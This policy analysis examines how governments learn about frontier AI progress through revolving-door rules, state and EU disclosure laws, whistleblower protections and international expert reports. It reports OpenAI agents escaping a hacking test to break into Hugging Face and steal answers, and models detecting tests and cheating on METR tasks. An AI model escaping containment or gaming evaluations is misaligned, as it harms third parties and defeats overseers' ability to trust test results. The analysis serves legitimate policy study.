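Governments could make people wait before moving between AI companies and government, but the effects would depend on the direction of the move. If an engineer had to wait a year between leaving OpenAI and joining AISI, most of their inside knowledge would be out of date when they started. A minister or adviser who had to wait a year before lobbying for an AI company would also know less about pending decisions, which is the purpose of the rule, though friendships with former colleagues would probably survive the year.

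It therefore makes sense to hire technical staff into government quickly, keep them out of decisions about their old employer, and apply the waiting period to people who leave government. But engineers who already take a pay cut to join AISI might refuse if they could not return to industry for a year afterwards. A ban only on lobbying would put off fewer of them.

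## Disclosure laws, employees who speak out and expert reports

A company that lets AISI test its models can stop at any time, but it can't opt out of a disclosure law. It also has less control over what its employees tell a regulator or what independent scientists publish. Anthropic privately estimated that its research had sped up almost twofold, and this estimate lay behind its August 2026 risk report. A good test of disclosure laws, employee reports and independent research is whether they would have revealed that estimate.

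### What companies must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in 2026, as the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model.

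Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office receives both the reports and the summaries in confidence.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No law required METR's assessment, so these rules don't cover it. If they did, the single reason Anthropic gave for redacting it might not be enough.

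New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting an incident, 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90% before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has passed a comparable law.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ operations, and must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how to comply. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time of release.

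| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
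| Redactions | Trade secrets, security and public safety | Much the same | Allowed in public summaries, but hardly at all in the AI Office's copy |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with Anthropic's annualized revenue of around $65 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The largest European fine on the same revenue would be nearly $2 billion.

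### A hack that fell outside the law

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an internal hacking test. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

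At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why it might not have. The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

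OpenAI's agents arguably met the first condition, since nobody had designed the test to make them attack a real company. The second is harder to meet when nobody is hurt and little money is lost. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company may also need to investigate an incident thoroughly to find out whether it meets these conditions, although reporting is meant to produce that kind of information. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same gap.

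Even a compulsory report would have needed only the date, the reason the incident qualified, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR and Redwood Research much more information, but it let them review only 18 days of activity, even though it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

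It is hard to find out what reports California has received, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and the first annual summary, with anonymized totals, isn't due until 2027. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition is too narrow or that companies are ignoring the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

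California has no routine way to check whether companies comply with SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, which gives them a reason to keep the wording vague. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and calls the relevant language in its framework ambiguous.

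### Would the laws have revealed the speed-up?

State disclosure laws probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to tell officials more than it told the public. The think tank IFP finds that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. California's internal-use summaries come closest. If Anthropic treated faster research as a possible route to catastrophe, its estimate of the speedup could have appeared in one of these summaries. But the company writes the summary itself, so it could have given the state the same "not yet by a factor of 2" that it gave the public.

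The duty also covers only assessments that a company chooses to make. Arnold and Llerena warn that a rule like this can backfire, because a company can avoid awkward disclosures by assessing less. The people who most need the information in a revealing summary also might never see it. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

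SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework. The attorney general would have trouble using that ban here, because "less than 2" was true of Anthropic's central estimate and the law exempts statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

The European code addresses the question more directly. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider as sources of risk. Under the code, companies should also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and state their assumptions. This gives the AI Office forecasts by insiders that it can later check, which are rare. But forecasts of what models will be able to do don't measure how fast the companies are working. The report on a new model may also arrive months after the company starts using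 it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would address the speed-up directly by requiring a report on an internal model that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research without being prompted to. A model that had helped to double a company's pace would seem to qualify, though lawyers could dispute the meaning of "materially" and "unprompted". The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is closer to SB 53. It would require confidential summaries of internal risks for the Commerce Department and incident reports within 72 hours.

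Neither bill has become law, and either one will have to start again if it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a third proposal, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which could remove some existing rules. Nobody has formally introduced it yet.

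California may move first. The state proposes wider incident reporting, compulsory outside testing and transparency about automated AI research in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Lawmakers introduced bills on some of these subjects in December. OpenAI's leaders opposed a tougher bill in 2024, but the company now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

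SB 53 may also deserve to be judged less strictly than this. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes it as a way to gather evidence for later laws and expects California to need new rules for AI that improves itself. On that view, revealing gaps in the first year is part of the law's purpose. But a legislature may need a year or more to close each gap, and Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in about that time.

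A law could instead require companies to report the pace itself. IFP lists figures that would help, including the gap between a company's internal and public models, and how much computing power it uses for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. It thinks the commercial objections are manageable, since the leading companies probably already know the general technical facts. But it would keep publication of these figures voluntary and impose legal duties only for risk management. Anthropic's redactions are a reason to doubt that voluntary publication would work, since the company was unusually willing to cooperate and still withheld much of this kind of information. Requiring companies to give the figures to the government in confidence would avoid most of the commercial harm.

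### What employees can disclose

Employees can tell a regulator things that their company is not legally required to report. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against employees for such disclosures, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

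Late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Critics argue in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) that the protections now cover too few people.

The special protection probably doesn't cover an Anthropic engineer who maintains training software, even if she has seen both versions of the August risk report. Fast research is also not in itself a specific danger. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, would protect her better because it covers any employee who reports a suspected violation. But she would have to believe that the public wording was unlawfully misleading, and risk her career by acting on that belief.

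The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York depend on the state's general labour law. The EU extends its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and former employees, and in some circumstances protects people who go public, but it is of limited use to someone working in San Francisco. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and hasn't passed, would protect people who report dangers to public safety as well as broken laws.

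In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and IFP later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to IFP, the letter rests on three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good response. The letter gave no specific justification for any of them.

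The number of signatures is still informative, because many of the signatories were asking for limits on their own employers' most valuable work, which is hard to dismiss as marketing. But they were a minority of the industry, since Google DeepMind alone has several times as many staff, and many of the signatories presumably had no access to the key results. Colleagues who disagreed had no letter of their own to sign, so the signatures don't show how many of them there were.

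The letter also shows what employees can't easily say in public. When IFP looked for evidence that AI was already speeding up progress, Anthropic's benchmark results suggested a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent results showed no recent speed-up as of August. Some signatories may have seen internal data that would help explain the difference, but they could not put it in an open letter.

Three months later, a dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain the boundaries are even for safety staff. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and says the dismissals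 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Companies need to be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets, but a company that wanted to silence critics could give the same reason. SB 53 may not help the researchers much, whoever is right. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to METR. METR's studies depend on conversations with staff, so if employees at other companies conclude that a frank answer could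 get them fired, future assessments will be less informative even when the company has agreed to them.

### International expert reports

Scientists who summarize published evidence can tell a government which claims most specialists accept, but they can't reveal a company's secrets. The largest such summary is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio and colleagues list 32 countries and international bodies that nominated experts to its advisory panel. The list includes China but not the United States, where most of the frontier companies are based.

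Panel members comment on a draft but can't veto it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers decide what to change, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, has ultimate responsibility for the text. This makes the report faster to produce than the UN's climate reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line. It also means that a country can nominate a panel member without endorsing the findings.

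The report's advisers disagree about a great deal. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to spread gradually like other technologies. Partly because of this disagreement, the report makes no policy recommendations and describes a range of outcomes. It describes slower progress, progress at the recent pace and dramatic acceleration as all plausible in the years to 2030. Hinton and Narayanan could both accept that range, but it is little help to a minister who has to choose a policy. The 2026 edition uses scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to try to be more specific.

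Delay is the bigger problem. The text of the first edition was finished in early December 2024. OpenAI announced o3's results later that month, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication in January 2025. The team then began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions, one in October 2025 and another in November.

The updates did not keep the second edition current for long. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If "reliably" means roughly an 80% success rate, that figure was about six times too low by 8 May, when METR's record at that success rate was just over three hours. Differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap, but any annual report will become outdated in this way. If time horizons double every four months, a figure that is correct when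 published will be eight times too low a year later. Publishing every six months would reduce that to 2.8 times.

The United Nations has started a second, broader assessment. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. It asked the panel for a summary report each year, with the first due at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. The UN panel gives countries without a testing institute a source of advice that no company or single government controls, but its figures will go out of date just as quickly because it also reports only once a year.

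Findings about how AI behaves stay useful longer than figures do. Bengio and colleagues also warned in February that safety tests were becoming less reliable, because models increasingly detected when they were being tested and exploited loopholes. Later that year, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks at a record rate, which fits the warning. A minister could still use the February edition in December to decide what to ask about a company's test results, but would need newer data on how long a task the best models can finish.
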